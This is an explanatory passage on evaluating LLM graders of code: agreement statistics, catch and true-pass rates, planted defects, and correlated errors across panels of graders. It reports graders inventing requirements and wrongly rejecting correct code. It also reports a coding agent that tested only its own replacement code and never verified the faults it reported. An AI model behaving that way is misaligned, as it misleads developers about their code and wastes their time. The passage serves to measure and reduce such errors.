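An agreement figure from 100 items can be a rough estimate when few items fail. If A had failed two of the ten items that it passed but B failed, their kappa would have been 0.44 instead of 0.32.

The bootstrap estimates the uncertainty in kappa. The developer draws 100 items at random from the list, allowing repeats and keeping every grader's mark for each item drawn, and calculates kappa again. After 1,000 or more repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. For A and B it runs from roughly 0.05 to 0.6. Zapf and colleagues found that this method worked well for both Fleiss' kappa and alpha, although its intervals were less dependable with three raters than with five or ten. They advise against the standard formula for Fleiss' kappa because its intervals were too often wrong. In their test, the 95% intervals from Krippendorff's own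 procedure for alpha typically contained the true value only about 60% of the time.

If a dozen requirements depend on the same cancellation page, one misunderstanding can change all of their marks. *SLR-Eval* handled this by resampling an agent's whole response instead of single criteria. The booking developer can similarly resample groups of items that concern the same feature. The interval will still describe only this application, since the data don't show how the graders would behave on another.

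Many papers also describe agreement in words. On the most common scale, from Landis and Koch, a kappa of 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged these boundaries were arbitrary. The interval for A and B runs from "slight" to "moderate", so calling their agreement "fair" would suggest more precision than the data support.

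The choice of measure can also change the label. *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1* reports that agreement between one pair of clinicians on diagnoses had a kappa of 0.565, which is "moderate", and an AC1 of 0.757, which would be "substantial" on the same scale. Vach and Gerke say the scale should never be used for AC1. Jukiewicz calls the best model's 0.47 "moderate" by one convention and "poor" by another in the same section.

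A threshold is easier to defend when somebody sets it in advance for a particular decision. *Agreement Is Not Validity* set a kappa of 0.70 beforehand as a benchmark for interpretation, and states that it is not a universal standard. The hairdresser's developer might decide before grading that any mandatory item with a split verdict goes to a person, whatever the overall kappa. Publishing the four counts for each pair of graders also helps, because readers can then calculate raw agreement, kappa or AC1.

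### Why two graders disagree

A low kappa is only a reason for the developer to read the disagreements. A and B disagree on 15 items, few enough to read them all, and the graders' written reasons will usually show why they disagreed.

Graders sometimes disagree because an item is ambiguous, as with "Customers can cancel up to 24 hours before an appointment." A passes it because cancelling two days ahead works. B fails it because cancelling one hour ahead also works. Both describe the application correctly, but they disagree about whether the item forbids late cancellations. The developer should ask the hairdresser, rewrite the item and have every grader mark it again in a new conversation. Jarmak recommends a similar cycle for human experts, who label the same sample, discuss their disagreements, revise the definitions and try fresh items. In one case Jarmak cites, six annotators repeated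 this until their kappa reached 0.88.

Other disagreements arise because one grader is stricter. Both graders may notice that the booking form has a field labelled "Ref." and understand that labels must be clear, but A passes it and B doesn't. A single case proves little, so the developer needs to look at the direction of all the disagreements. A alone passed 10 items and B alone passed 5. If neither were stricter, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 30% of the time, so this is not good evidence that A is more lenient. The split of 86 out of 88 in *SLR-Eval* is far too uneven to be chance. Comparing the two kinds of disagreement in this way is the basis of McNemar's test, which *Agreement Is Not Validity* uses to check whether models and people differ systematically in how often they choose "not applicable". Adding examples of acceptable and unacceptable work to the rubric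 item can help the graders apply a similar standard.

Disagreements are most valuable when one grader finds something the other missed. Suppose only the hairdresser should be able to see customers' phone numbers. Grader A looks at the public calendar, sees no numbers and passes the item. Grader B reads the data the server sends to the calendar and finds the numbers there. More lenient instructions or a clearer item would not help. The developer can check by requesting the calendar data without logging in and looking for the phone numbers.

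## Checking the graders against known answers

When the developer requests the calendar data and finds the phone numbers in it, this shows that grader A was wrong. The developer can also check items on which the graders agree. After checking enough items, the developer can estimate how often each grader is wrong, and in which direction.

### Two rates instead of one

A grader's true-pass rate is the share of sound items it passes. Its catch rate is the share of defective items it fails. Research papers usually call these rates sensitivity and specificity, but the names swap if a paper counts a defect as the "positive" result.

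Suppose known answers for all 100 booking requirements show that 90 are sound and 10 are defective. Grader A failed 10 requirements, 5 of which were defective. Grader B failed 15, 7 of which were defective.

| Grader | True-pass rate | Catch rate | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94% | 50% | 90% |
| B | 91% | 70% | 89% |
| A grader that passes everything | 100% | 0% | 90% |

By overall accuracy, A looks slightly better than B and no better than a grader that never reads the code. If $s$ is the share of sound items, $T$ the true-pass rate and $C$ the catch rate, then

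$$\text{accuracy} = sT + (1-s)C$$

When 90% of the items are sound, the true-pass rate counts nine times as much as the catch rate in overall accuracy. Overall accuracy therefore overstates how good lenient graders are, and the overstatement grows as the application improves.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the two rates. A scores 72%, B 81%, and the grader that passes everything 50%. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends this measure for choosing a judge that will compare several systems. The gap a judge reports between two systems' pass rates is the true gap multiplied by $T + C - 1$, so a true gap of 10 points would appear as about 4 points in A's marks and 6 in B's. You can also use the same two rates to correct a reported pass rate.

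In one example, two judges looked for policy violations in 1,000 responses, 83 of which contained one. The judge with 90% accuracy caught 47 violations, and the judge with 85% accuracy caught 63. The second judge has the higher balanced accuracy, but it also raised 133 false alarms compared with the first judge's 69, which is four more for each additional violation it caught. That might be acceptable when checking for double bookings but not when checking the wording of a button. A single score hides this tradeoff, so the developer should report both the share of violations caught and the false alarm rate.

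### Where known answers come from

Running the code is the easiest way to get known answers, but the tests may be wrong. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, audited three collections of short programs that researchers use to test code graders. Each pairs correct programs with buggy ones. In MBPP, the released test code defined its checks but never ran them, so every program that loaded passed, including 252 buggy ones. In QuixBugs, the tests ran, but 35 of the 40 buggy programs still passed. One MBPP task asks for the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input, and gives 4 as the answer for 5, although 4! is 24, which is not divisible by 5.

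Farrag removed the programs whose labels failed the audit, leaving 424 labelled "correct". Further checks, mostly on programs that the graders had rejected, showed that 79 of the 424 were also defective, some of them only for extremely large numbers. One round of checks exposed 39 of the 79, and in 29 of those cases a grader had already identified the defect. If a grader contradicts a test, the developer should therefore read the grader's reason before counting an error. The developer should also check a few undisputed items, because wrong labels that the graders agreed with would otherwise stay in the data and make the graders look more accurate than they are.

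An application built by a strong model may contain too few defects to measure a catch rate. The developer can create more by breaking things that work. In one copy of the booking application, the developer might move the line that sends the confirmation email above the line that saves the booking, and in another, delete the database rule against double bookings. Each copy should contain one defect, and each grader should grade the item that the defect breaks. Failing that item counts as a catch unless the grader had also failed it in the intact application.

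As controls, the developer can make harmless edits, such as renaming a local variable or adding a comment that describes the next line, and have the graders mark the item again. Without these controls, a grader that changes its verdict whenever the code changes would seem very good at detecting defects.

Planted defects also need to be verified. Wang and colleagues had a model plant the defects in GUITAR-Bench and record, for each one, the correct behaviour, the symptom a user would see and a short script of clicks to reproduce it. The researchers did not accept this account until they had verified it. Farrag's audit shows why verification is necessary. Of 528 different "buggy" programs in MBPP, 277 did not compile, mostly because of faulty indentation. The prompt told graders to ignore indentation, and 28 of these programs were apparently correct once someone restored it. A grader that passed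 those 28 was following its instructions, but the scoring counted each pass as a missed bug.

Planted defects may also be unlike real ones. *SWE-Hub* (2026) notes that mechanically produced bugs often lack the nuance of real errors. Its remedy is to hide the body of a function and have a model rewrite it, which tends to produce code that fails to handle cases such as an empty list. *Diff-Based Code Corruption using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking* (2026) describes a model trained to plant bugs that resemble typical human mistakes. Its training data were pairs of similar programs, one accepted by an automatic checker and one rejected. Model A's mistakes may differ from people's, so the most realistic defects to plant are probably those that model A made in earlier versions of the application and later fixed.

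A catch rate therefore applies only to the kind of defect and program it was measured on. Farrag's graders caught about 99% of the bugs in short functions, whereas the best agent in GUITAR-Bench caught fewer than three quarters of the defects in whole web applications.

Some items, such as whether the code will be easy to change, can't be settled by tests or planted defects and need human review. Preferably, two people mark these items separately, without seeing the graders' verdicts. This is slow, and the two will often disagree.

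### Four graders and 517 contest programs

*LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation* (Amin, Watanobe and colleagues, 2026) combined execution results with planted defects. Alongside a programming contest at the University of Aizu in Japan, 15 people tackled its 13 problems with any AI tools they liked. Of their 517 submissions, 158 passed the contest's hidden tests. The organisers had written the problems without AI and kept them secret until the contest began, so the graders are unlikely to have memorised solutions.

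GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash then read each program, without running it, and estimated the probability that the contest had accepted it. The researchers compared these estimates with the real verdicts using ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen accepted program has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen rejected one, with ties counting as half. Random estimates give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. ROC-AUC uses no pass mark, so a strict grader and a lenient one can do equally well.

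In an earlier run, the graders received only an identifier for each problem, not its text. Supplying the problem statement raised ROC-AUC by 0.130 for Gemini, 0.141 for Claude and 0.295 for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 rose from about 0.53, barely better than guessing, to 0.82. DeepSeek also improved, but the researchers could not determine which DeepSeek model they had used in the earlier run.

The problem statement doesn't account for all of the improvement, because the second run also included better-chosen extracts from the participants' conversations with their AI tools. Without any extracts, Gemini's gain was 0.095 and Claude's was 0.065, which could be due to chance. Still, the original mistake is easy to repeat in a rubric. For example, a grader can't judge "Cancellations follow the salon's policy" unless the prompt includes the policy.

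Amin and colleagues next altered 134 accepted programs. They planted 348 defects, each a single change: storing a number in a type that may be too small for it, moving a boundary by one, ending a loop one step early, or turning a plus into a minus. They also made 207 harmless edits, such as adding a comment. For each grader, the main analysis includes only programs that it had originally given a probability of at least 0.5. A fall of more than 0.05 counts as a reaction:

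| Grader | ROC-AUC on contest attempts | ROC-AUC, defects against harmless edits | Reacted to defects | Reacted to harmless edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.924 | 0.848 | 76% | 15% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.821 | 0.866 | 78% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.769 | 0.751 | 56% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.699 | 0.838 | 69% | 1% |

Claude and Gemini did about equally well on the contest attempts, where their 95% intervals overlap (0.633 to 0.763 and 0.719 to 0.817). Claude was clearly better on planted defects, at 0.838 against 0.751, and it reacted to only 1 of 129 harmless edits. One possible reason for the difference is that the contest rejected 147 attempts for running too slowly, while none of the planted defects concerned speed. Judging whether an algorithm is fast enough may be a different skill from noticing a wrong boundary. Gemini was also weak on the subtlest defect, a number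 type that is too small, which lowered its score by 0.22 on average, compared with 0.40 to 0.45 for the others.

These figures may understate how well the graders detect defects. The researchers could not run the altered programs through the contest's hidden tests, and 35 of the planted changes were in places where they may have had no effect.

The graders' probabilities were much cruder than they looked. Across the inputs, a grader used only 8 to 31 distinct values for all 517 attempts. Gemini gave 181 of the attempts a probability of exactly 1.00. The contest had accepted only 40% to 50% of the programs that Claude or Gemini gave a probability above 0.85.

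Choosing a reliable pass mark on such a scale is also hard. When GPT-5.2 saw only the code and the problem, its pass-or-fail decisions correlated at 0.37 with the contest's verdicts if the researchers chose the pass mark using the same programs. The correlation fell to about 0.14 when they chose it using other programs. Anyone who turns scores into pass-or-fail decisions should therefore set the pass mark on one set of known answers and test it on another.

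Agreement between the graders was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.435 after the researchers split each grader's scores at its own median. DeepSeek agreed least with the others on average but predicted the contest's verdicts best. The differences in agreement were small enough to be chance, but removing a grader just because it disagrees with the others is risky, since here that would have removed the best predictor.

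The researchers also built a panel by ranking the programs separately for each grader and averaging the four ranks. The panel's ROC-AUC was 0.873, higher than the average member's 0.803 but about 0.05 below DeepSeek's. A panel is a sensible default for someone who doesn't know which grader is best, because it avoids relying on the worst one. Someone with good known answers to test the graders against might do better with one well-chosen grader.

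The standard for "good" is high, though. The 517 attempts came from only 13 problems, and once the researchers accounted for this, DeepSeek's lead over GPT-5.2 was no longer clear. Gemini's overall ROC-AUC was respectable, but on one problem it was 0.06, meaning Gemini ranked the programs almost exactly backwards. The programs were also short, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are over a year old. The ranking of the four models is therefore less useful now than the method of testing them.

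### Rejecting correct code

DeepSeek made 47 wrong decisions in the Aizu study, and 30 of them rejected programs that the contest had accepted. It was confident in 27 of those 30 rejections, estimating the probability of acceptance at 0.2 or less. A grader like this wastes the developer's time on faults that don't exist, and a builder that acts on its feedback may break working code.

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, call this tendency overcorrection. They gave five models the three collections that Farrag later audited, and asked whether each program met its written requirement. One prompt asked only for yes or no. Another also asked for an explanation, and a third asked for an explanation and a fix. GPT-4o rejected these shares of the correct programs:

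| What the prompt asked for | HumanEval | MBPP | QuixBugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | 26.2% | 35.9% | 35.0% |
| Verdict and explanation | 58.5% | 74.1% | 45.0% |
| Verdict, explanation and fix | 73.2% | 87.9% | 60.0% |

GPT-4o was the most extreme case among the closed models. On HumanEval, Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 26.2% to 36.0%, and Mistral's model improved slightly when asked for an explanation but got worse when also asked for a fix. Asking for both mostly made the graders stricter. Averaged over all the models and collections, it raised the share of correct programs rejected from 41.9% to 60.7% and reduced the share of buggy programs accepted from 11.5% to 7.9%.

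Jin and Chen sorted the reasons given in 4,190 wrongful rejections. In nearly half (48.2%), the grader made a general claim that the logic was wrong, often without an example to show it. In another 14.1% it invented a requirement, in 13.2% it alleged a mistake at a boundary, and in 11.7% it misread the task. Complaints about style or speed were rare. A grader that fails an item should therefore have to quote the part of the requirement that the code breaks and give an input that shows the failure, so the developer can try it.

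When a grader rejects a program, one automatic remedy is to run the program and the grader's proposed fix on the same inputs. If the two behave identically, or the fix fails where the original works, the rejection becomes a pass. On HumanEval, this cut the average share of correct programs rejected from 54.8% to 16.3%, but it also let a few more buggy programs through. The remedy depends on good tests.

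Farrag repeated the experiment in November 2026 with six newer models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. Asking for an explanation and a fix still increased wrongful rejections, but by only 5.4 percentage points on the audited programs. After Farrag also accounted for defects found later, the increase was smaller still, from 3.7% to 5.9%. The models had improved greatly, but faulty labels had also exaggerated the problem. Larger models were less affected. Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8% of the audited correct programs under the longest prompt, compared with 18.6% for Claude Haiku 5.5.

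The extra output was useful. When the newer graders correctly rejected a buggy program, other models judged that the explanation identified the planted bug 99.5% of the time, and 93.1% of the graders' fixes passed the tests. For 100 programs, 10 of them buggy, Farrag estimates that the longest prompt causes about two additional false alarms and provides about nine working fixes. Both prompts catch 9.9 of the 10 bugs.

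Even so, about 35% of the rejections in that example would be of correct code, because there are nine times as many correct programs as buggy ones. If 30 of the 100 were buggy, the figure would be 12%. The share of a grader's rejections that are wrong therefore depends heavily on the quality of the application, which is another reason to state the two rates separately. Applying fixes automatically is also risky, because 28.9% of the fixes for programs that were already correct failed the tests or did not run.

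For the booking panel, it makes sense to ask for a verdict and the evidence for it, and to request a fix later for items that have actually failed. Letting a grader run code doesn't by itself prevent overcorrection. In a small additional experiment, Farrag had OpenAI's coding agent, using GPT-6.2 Astra, review 300 HumanEval programs. It caught every bug but rejected 18.2% of the correct programs. The agent used commands in 171 reviews. In 168 of those, it replaced the program with its own fix and ran only the fix, so it never tested whether the fault it had reported was real.

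### When people disagree about the answer

Researchers often check graders of code quality against the average or median of several people's marks. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, reanalysed three sets of human ratings to see what combining the marks conceals. The ratings covered code summaries, the readability of Java code, and commit messages, which are developers' short descriptions of a change.

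Six people rated each of 400 commit messages from 0 to 4. All six gave the same mark to only 8.5% of the messages for how well they described the change. For how well they explained the reason for the change, the marks differed by two or more points on half of the messages. For readability, Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.23 among nine raters.

A model can appear to beat people on such items when it is compared with their median mark, which smooths out individual quirks and is therefore easier to agree with than any one person. For the half of the messages with the widest disagreement about reasons, alpha was 0.63 between GPT-4 and the median human mark, but 0.40 among the people. When He and colleagues instead compared each person with the median of the other five, alpha was 0.57, and GPT-4's remaining lead could be due to chance.

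A subtler problem with studying only the disputed items is that people's agreement on them is bound to be low, because the researchers picked items on which those people disagreed. A grader whose marks weren't used to pick the items doesn't have this disadvantage. On disputed code summaries, GPT-4 Turbo seemed far better than the raters at judging whether a summary covered the important content. But when the researchers picked the items using disagreements between only two of the human raters, the third gained a similar advantage.

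Newer models still agreed with human graders less than people agreed with each other. For explaining reasons, alpha with the median mark over all the commit messages was 0.60 for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and 0.64 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 0.78 for a person measured against the others. For readability, alpha was 0.17 to 0.19 for the three models and 0.40 for people. He and colleagues advise keeping human review for items on which people disagree.

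Models also grade by different criteria than people do. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* tested how well 13 judge models could predict which of two AI suggestions a developer had chosen while working. Even after the researchers discarded predictions that changed with the order of the suggestions, the best judge for each kind of work was right 56% to 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

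The researchers then estimated which qualities were associated with the judges' and developers' choices. For code that completes a half-written file, the judges put more weight than developers on whether the logic fitted the task, and less on whether the code was explicit and clear. They also undervalued clarity when the developer had asked for an edit. In chat, the judges favoured longer explanations, while developers preferred shorter ones and answers suited to their field. These estimates are indirect because another model scored the suggestions for each quality.

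The developers' choices are not a perfect standard either. When other people judged the same pairs, their majority matched the original developer's choice 83% of the time for completions, 70% for chat and 67% for edits. Each figure comes from only 30 examples. Some of the disagreement is probably a matter of taste, and some comes from knowledge of the project that outsiders lack.

This matters for items such as "The booking code is easy to change", but not for whether two customers can book the same slot, which a test can settle. If two reviewers still disagree about an item after discussing it, it has no known answer, and the developer should leave it out of the true-pass and catch rates. The report should say how many items the developer left out, because the remaining ones are probably easier. The reviewers should include the person who will maintain the code, since that person's preferences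 are the ones that count.

### How many known answers are enough

Suppose the developer plants 20 defects in the booking application, one per copy, and model B catches 15. Its catch rate is 75%, but another 20 defects of the same kind might give a rather different result. A common way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval. For an observed rate $\hat{p}$ from $n$ items, with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, it is

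$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $\hat{p} = 0.75$ and $n = 20$, the interval runs from about 53% to 89%, so Model B might miss anywhere from one defect in nine to almost half of them.

| Defects caught | Catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 50% | 24% to 76% |
| 15 of 20 | 75% | 53% to 89% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 84% to 100% |
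| 60 of 80 | 75% | 65% to 83% |

Testing on four times as many defects makes the interval about half as wide. The first row shows A's result on the ten real defects in the earlier example, which are too few on their own to establish its catch rate. The true-pass rate is easier to measure because most requirements are sound, so there are plenty to check.

The formula assumes that the defects are independent. Defects in the same code, like requirements that depend on the same page, make the real uncertainty greater than the interval shows, so it is better to spread the defects over booking, cancellation, reminders and customer accounts. With 20 defects and 20 harmless edits, each grader marks 40 additional items, or 120 for the whole panel.

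All three graders should mark the same altered copies so that the developer can compare them defect by defect. Suppose model C catches 11 of the 20 defects, missing five that B caught and catching one that B missed. If the two were equally good, a split at least as uneven as five to one would still happen about 22% of the time. Twenty defects are enough to identify a grader that catches only four, whose interval runs from about 8% to 42%, but they will rarely show which of two decent graders is better.

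## Finding out whether the graders make the same mistakes

Testing the graders on items with known answers shows how often each one is wrong and whether they are wrong on the same items. This overlap largely determines how much a second or third grader helps.

The case for adding graders goes back to a theorem about juries that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. Suppose all jurors are equally good, each is right more than half the time, and their errors are independent. Then a majority of three or more is right more often than a single juror, and it approaches certainty as the jury grows. Three graders that are each right 80% of the time would give a majority that is right with probability

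$$3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 + 0.8^3 = 0.896$$

Five such graders would reach 94.2%, and nine would reach 98.0%. But if the three graders always make the same mistakes, the majority stays at 80%, no matter how many more of the same kind the developer adds.

The theorem's other condition, that each grader is right more than half the time, can fail too. A grader that is right on 80% of all items may still catch fewer than half of the defects, and a majority vote of such graders is then less accurate on defective items than a single grader. If three independent graders each catch 40% of the defects, a majority vote catches only 35%.

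### Counting effective graders

To measure shared errors, the developer gives each grader a column with a 1 for every item it got wrong and a 0 for every item it got right. The correlation between two such columns is the phi coefficient. If grader A is wrong on a share $e_A$ of the items, B on a share $e_B$, and both on a share $e_{AB}$, then

$$\phi = \frac{e_{AB} - e_A e_B}{\sqrt{e_A(1-e_A)\,e_B(1-e_B)}}$$

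On the 100 booking requirements, A made 10 mistakes and B made 11. They gave different marks on 15 items, and whenever two graders disagree on a yes-or-no item, exactly one of them is wrong. Both were therefore wrong on (10 + 11 − 15) / 2 = 3 items, which gives a correlation of 0.20. Suppose that C made 14 mistakes:

| Pair | Items both got wrong | Expected if errors were independent | Correlation |
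|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3 | 1.1 | 0.20 |
| A and C | 5 | 1.4 | 0.35 |
| B and C | 7 | 1.5 | 0.50 |

A formula from the survey statistician Leslie Kish converts the average correlation $r$ into an effective number of graders. Kish wanted to know how much information a survey loses when people in the same cluster give similar answers. The average of $k$ equally correlated error records varies as much as the average of a smaller number of independent ones:

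$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

The average correlation in the table is 0.35, so A, B and C count as about 1.8 independent graders. If all three are wrong together on two items, a majority vote gets 11 items wrong. Independent graders with the same error rates would get about 4 wrong. The vote does no better here than A alone, which got 10 wrong.

With a correlation of 0.39, extra graders soon stop adding much:

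| Graders | Effective number |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 2.0 |
| 9 | 2.2 |
| No limit | 2.6 |

The last figure is $1/r$, which no number of graders can exceed.

Some of the correlation arises because defects are harder to grade than sound items. A was wrong on 5 of the 10 defective requirements but only 5 of the 90 sound ones, and B was wrong on 3 of the defective ones and 8 of the sound ones. If they had erred independently within each group, they would still have shared about 1.9 mistakes on average. The developer should therefore also calculate the correlation for defects alone, where shared mistakes matter most. Of the 20 planted defects, B missed five and C missed nine, and they missed four of the same ones, which gives a correlation of 0.41.

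These estimates are rough, since one more shared mistake would raise the correlation between A and B from 0.20 to 0.31. Kohli found that the effective number stabilized after about 200 to 300 items, with models that got roughly a third of the items wrong. A panel that gets only a tenth wrong needs more items, perhaps pooled from several applications.

### Nine models, about two votes

Kohli's study demonstrates the problem most clearly. It tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, on three datasets of 1,000 items each. In two datasets, the models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, they chose the better of two explanations for a pair of events. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. Kohli then repeated the test on RewardBench, where the models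 chose the better of two chatbot answers.

To find out how well the real judges would have done if they were independent, Kohli simulated nine judges that had the same error patterns but voted independently on items of similar difficulty.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes from nine models | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
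| Expected if independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |
| Best single model | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |

On MNLI, the average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. All nine models were wrong on the same 51 items, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Removing any one of six models improved the accuracy of the majority vote.

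Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels, and raising the randomness of the answers hardly changed the effective number. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced it to 1.94.

The best single model did about as well as the panel on MNLI and beat it on the other three. This comparison slightly favors the single model, because Kohli used the same known answers to identify it as the best. A developer without known answers might have picked a different model.

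Some of the shared errors may also not have been errors. Kohli drew a third of the items from those on which people disagreed most, and 36 of the 51 items that every model got wrong came from that third. On average, 35% of the people had given the panel's "wrong" answer. But ambiguity can't explain all of the overlap, because the nine models still counted as only 2.67 independent models on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed. RewardBench, which has fixed answers, also gave the lowest figure of the four datasets.

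None of these tasks was code review, where Kohli says the correlation may differ. The figure of two votes is therefore a reason to measure the booking panel, but it shouldn't be used as an estimate for that panel.

### Different providers help, but not much

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models from different providers make different mistakes, using the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a separate leaderboard, with 349 models and usually more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

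Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. More accurate graders make fewer mistakes, but those mistakes may overlap more.

The developer can't use this measure for a yes-or-no rubric. If two graders are both wrong about an item, they must have given the same answer, so the figure would always be 100%. The phi coefficient avoids this problem because it depends on how often both graders are wrong about the same item.

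Kohli found only a small advantage from mixing families. Pairs from the same family had an average correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different families. Both the highest correlation (0.60, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) and the lowest (0.16, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout) were between models from different families. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports a clearer difference among 21 combinations of model and prompt that checked labels for products in online shops. The correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them, and a new family added more to the panel than a new prompt. Even so, the 21 combinations counted as only 2.6 independent votes.

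A different kind of model may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary language models with two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no explanation. The language models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time on the errors that Jev, one of the decision models, made most confidently. Independent errors would have matched about half the time. More expensive models from the same providers repeated those errors. Questionable human labels could explain some of this, because judges that were all correct would seem to share a mistake if the label was wrong. The rubrics covered essays, chemistry answers and conversations, but no code.

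### Shared misses in code

The nearest thing to an effective number for code comes from Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of work, a third of them code and the rest tutorials and presentation scripts. Song planted five errors in each and had models review them. One review by Claude in a new conversation and one by GPT-5.4 gave these results:

| | GPT-5.4 found it | GPT-5.4 missed it |
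|---|---|---|
| Claude found it | 35 | 21 |
| Claude missed it | 29 | 65 |

The correlation between their misses is 0.31, so the two reviewers are equivalent to about 1.5 independent reviewers. Together they found 56.7% of the errors, while two independent reviewers with the same individual results would have found about 64%.

Two reviews by Claude found only 42.7% of the errors. GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer, so this is weaker evidence for using a second provider than it appears. On the pieces where Song could compare them, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 52% of the errors and the mixed pair found 57%, a difference that could be chance. The data also has problems, because a program matched the reviewers' comments to the planted errors without a manual check, and the records of Claude's reviews are summaries of its output.

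In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) tested AI reviewers on harder defects in general-purpose code. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote short Python functions, and Dong kept 110 that passed the tests Haiku had seen but failed hidden ones. GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 10.7% of these in one reading and 30.0% in at least one of eight. Twenty readings by three models flagged 48.2%, leaving 57 unflagged. Forty readings by six models still left 32 unflagged.

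The extra readings also raised false alarms. The eight readings by GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 16% of a sample of correct functions at least once, and the twenty readings by three models flagged 36%. A panel that fails an item whenever any member objects will therefore catch more defects but also reject more correct work.

Many of the shared misses probably came from unclear specifications. Two AI raters judged that in 44 of the 57 cases, the written specification didn't establish what the hidden test required. No human checked these judgments, and the raters made them after seeing the results. If they are right, those cases needed a clearer specification, and adding another grader would have helped little. When all three booking graders miss a defect, the developer should first check whether the requirement is clear.

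*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives an example with newer models. Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 reviewed fixes for Django, a Python framework for building websites, at three levels of effort. Every combination of model and effort accepted at least 45% of the faulty fixes. The researchers had dropped three other fixes from the sample by mistake and had the models review them later. All 27 of those reviews accepted the fix, although two of the three fixes were faulty.

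At the acceptance rates in the main study, nine independent reviews would all accept a given faulty fix less than 1% of the time. Anyone who had treated these nine reviews as independent would therefore have been very sure of a wrong answer. However, two fixes are weak evidence, and the reviewers were three closely related models.

### A panel or the best single grader

Kohli's results seem to contradict Verga and colleagues, whose panel of three small models did better than GPT-4. Kohli's explanation is that their study compared the panel with the average judge, which a panel beats easily. But their tables also list each judge separately, and the panel usually beat the best one, though by small margins. These are the kappas with human judgments on three question-answering datasets:

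| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Panel of the last three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The best single judge was Claude Haiku on two datasets and Command R on the third. A developer who chose GPT-4 because it was the most capable model would have had the worst judge on two of the three. The best argument for a panel is that developers rarely know in advance which grader will be best, and the panel ranked first or second on every dataset.

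The difference in accuracy between panel members helps reconcile the two studies. Suppose one grader is right 95% of the time and two are right 80% of the time. Even if their errors are independent, the majority is right only 94.4% of the time, because the weaker two sometimes outvote the best one when it is right. Verga and colleagues' three judges were closely matched, whereas Kohli's best model was 6.5 points ahead of the panel on SNLI. The SynthAVE panel beat all its members, while the panel in the Aizu contest study beat its average member but not its best.

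If known answers show that one grader is clearly better, the developer should not let two weaker ones outvote it.

### What a unanimous verdict is worth

On Kohli's MNLI items, the majority was right 90.9% of the time when all nine models agreed and 63.1% of the time when they did not. Disagreement is therefore a good way to find mistakes. But 9.1% of the unanimous verdicts were wrong, compared with the roughly 0.02% expected from nine independent judges.

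Agreement can be even weaker evidence that an answer is right when it comes from one model repeating itself. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 people on a graduate computing course had collected by asking models in the GPT-4.1 family each question 50 times. In 77% of cases on a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases.

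GPT-4.1's most common answer was wrong in 52% of all cases, so the 48% error rate when it was consistent is partly due to hard questions. But this also means that its consistency was almost no help in judging whether an answer was right. Consistency was a better guide for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, whose error rate on the same questions fell from 48% overall to 36% when it was consistent. GPT-4.1 was the more consistent of the two models but no more accurate.

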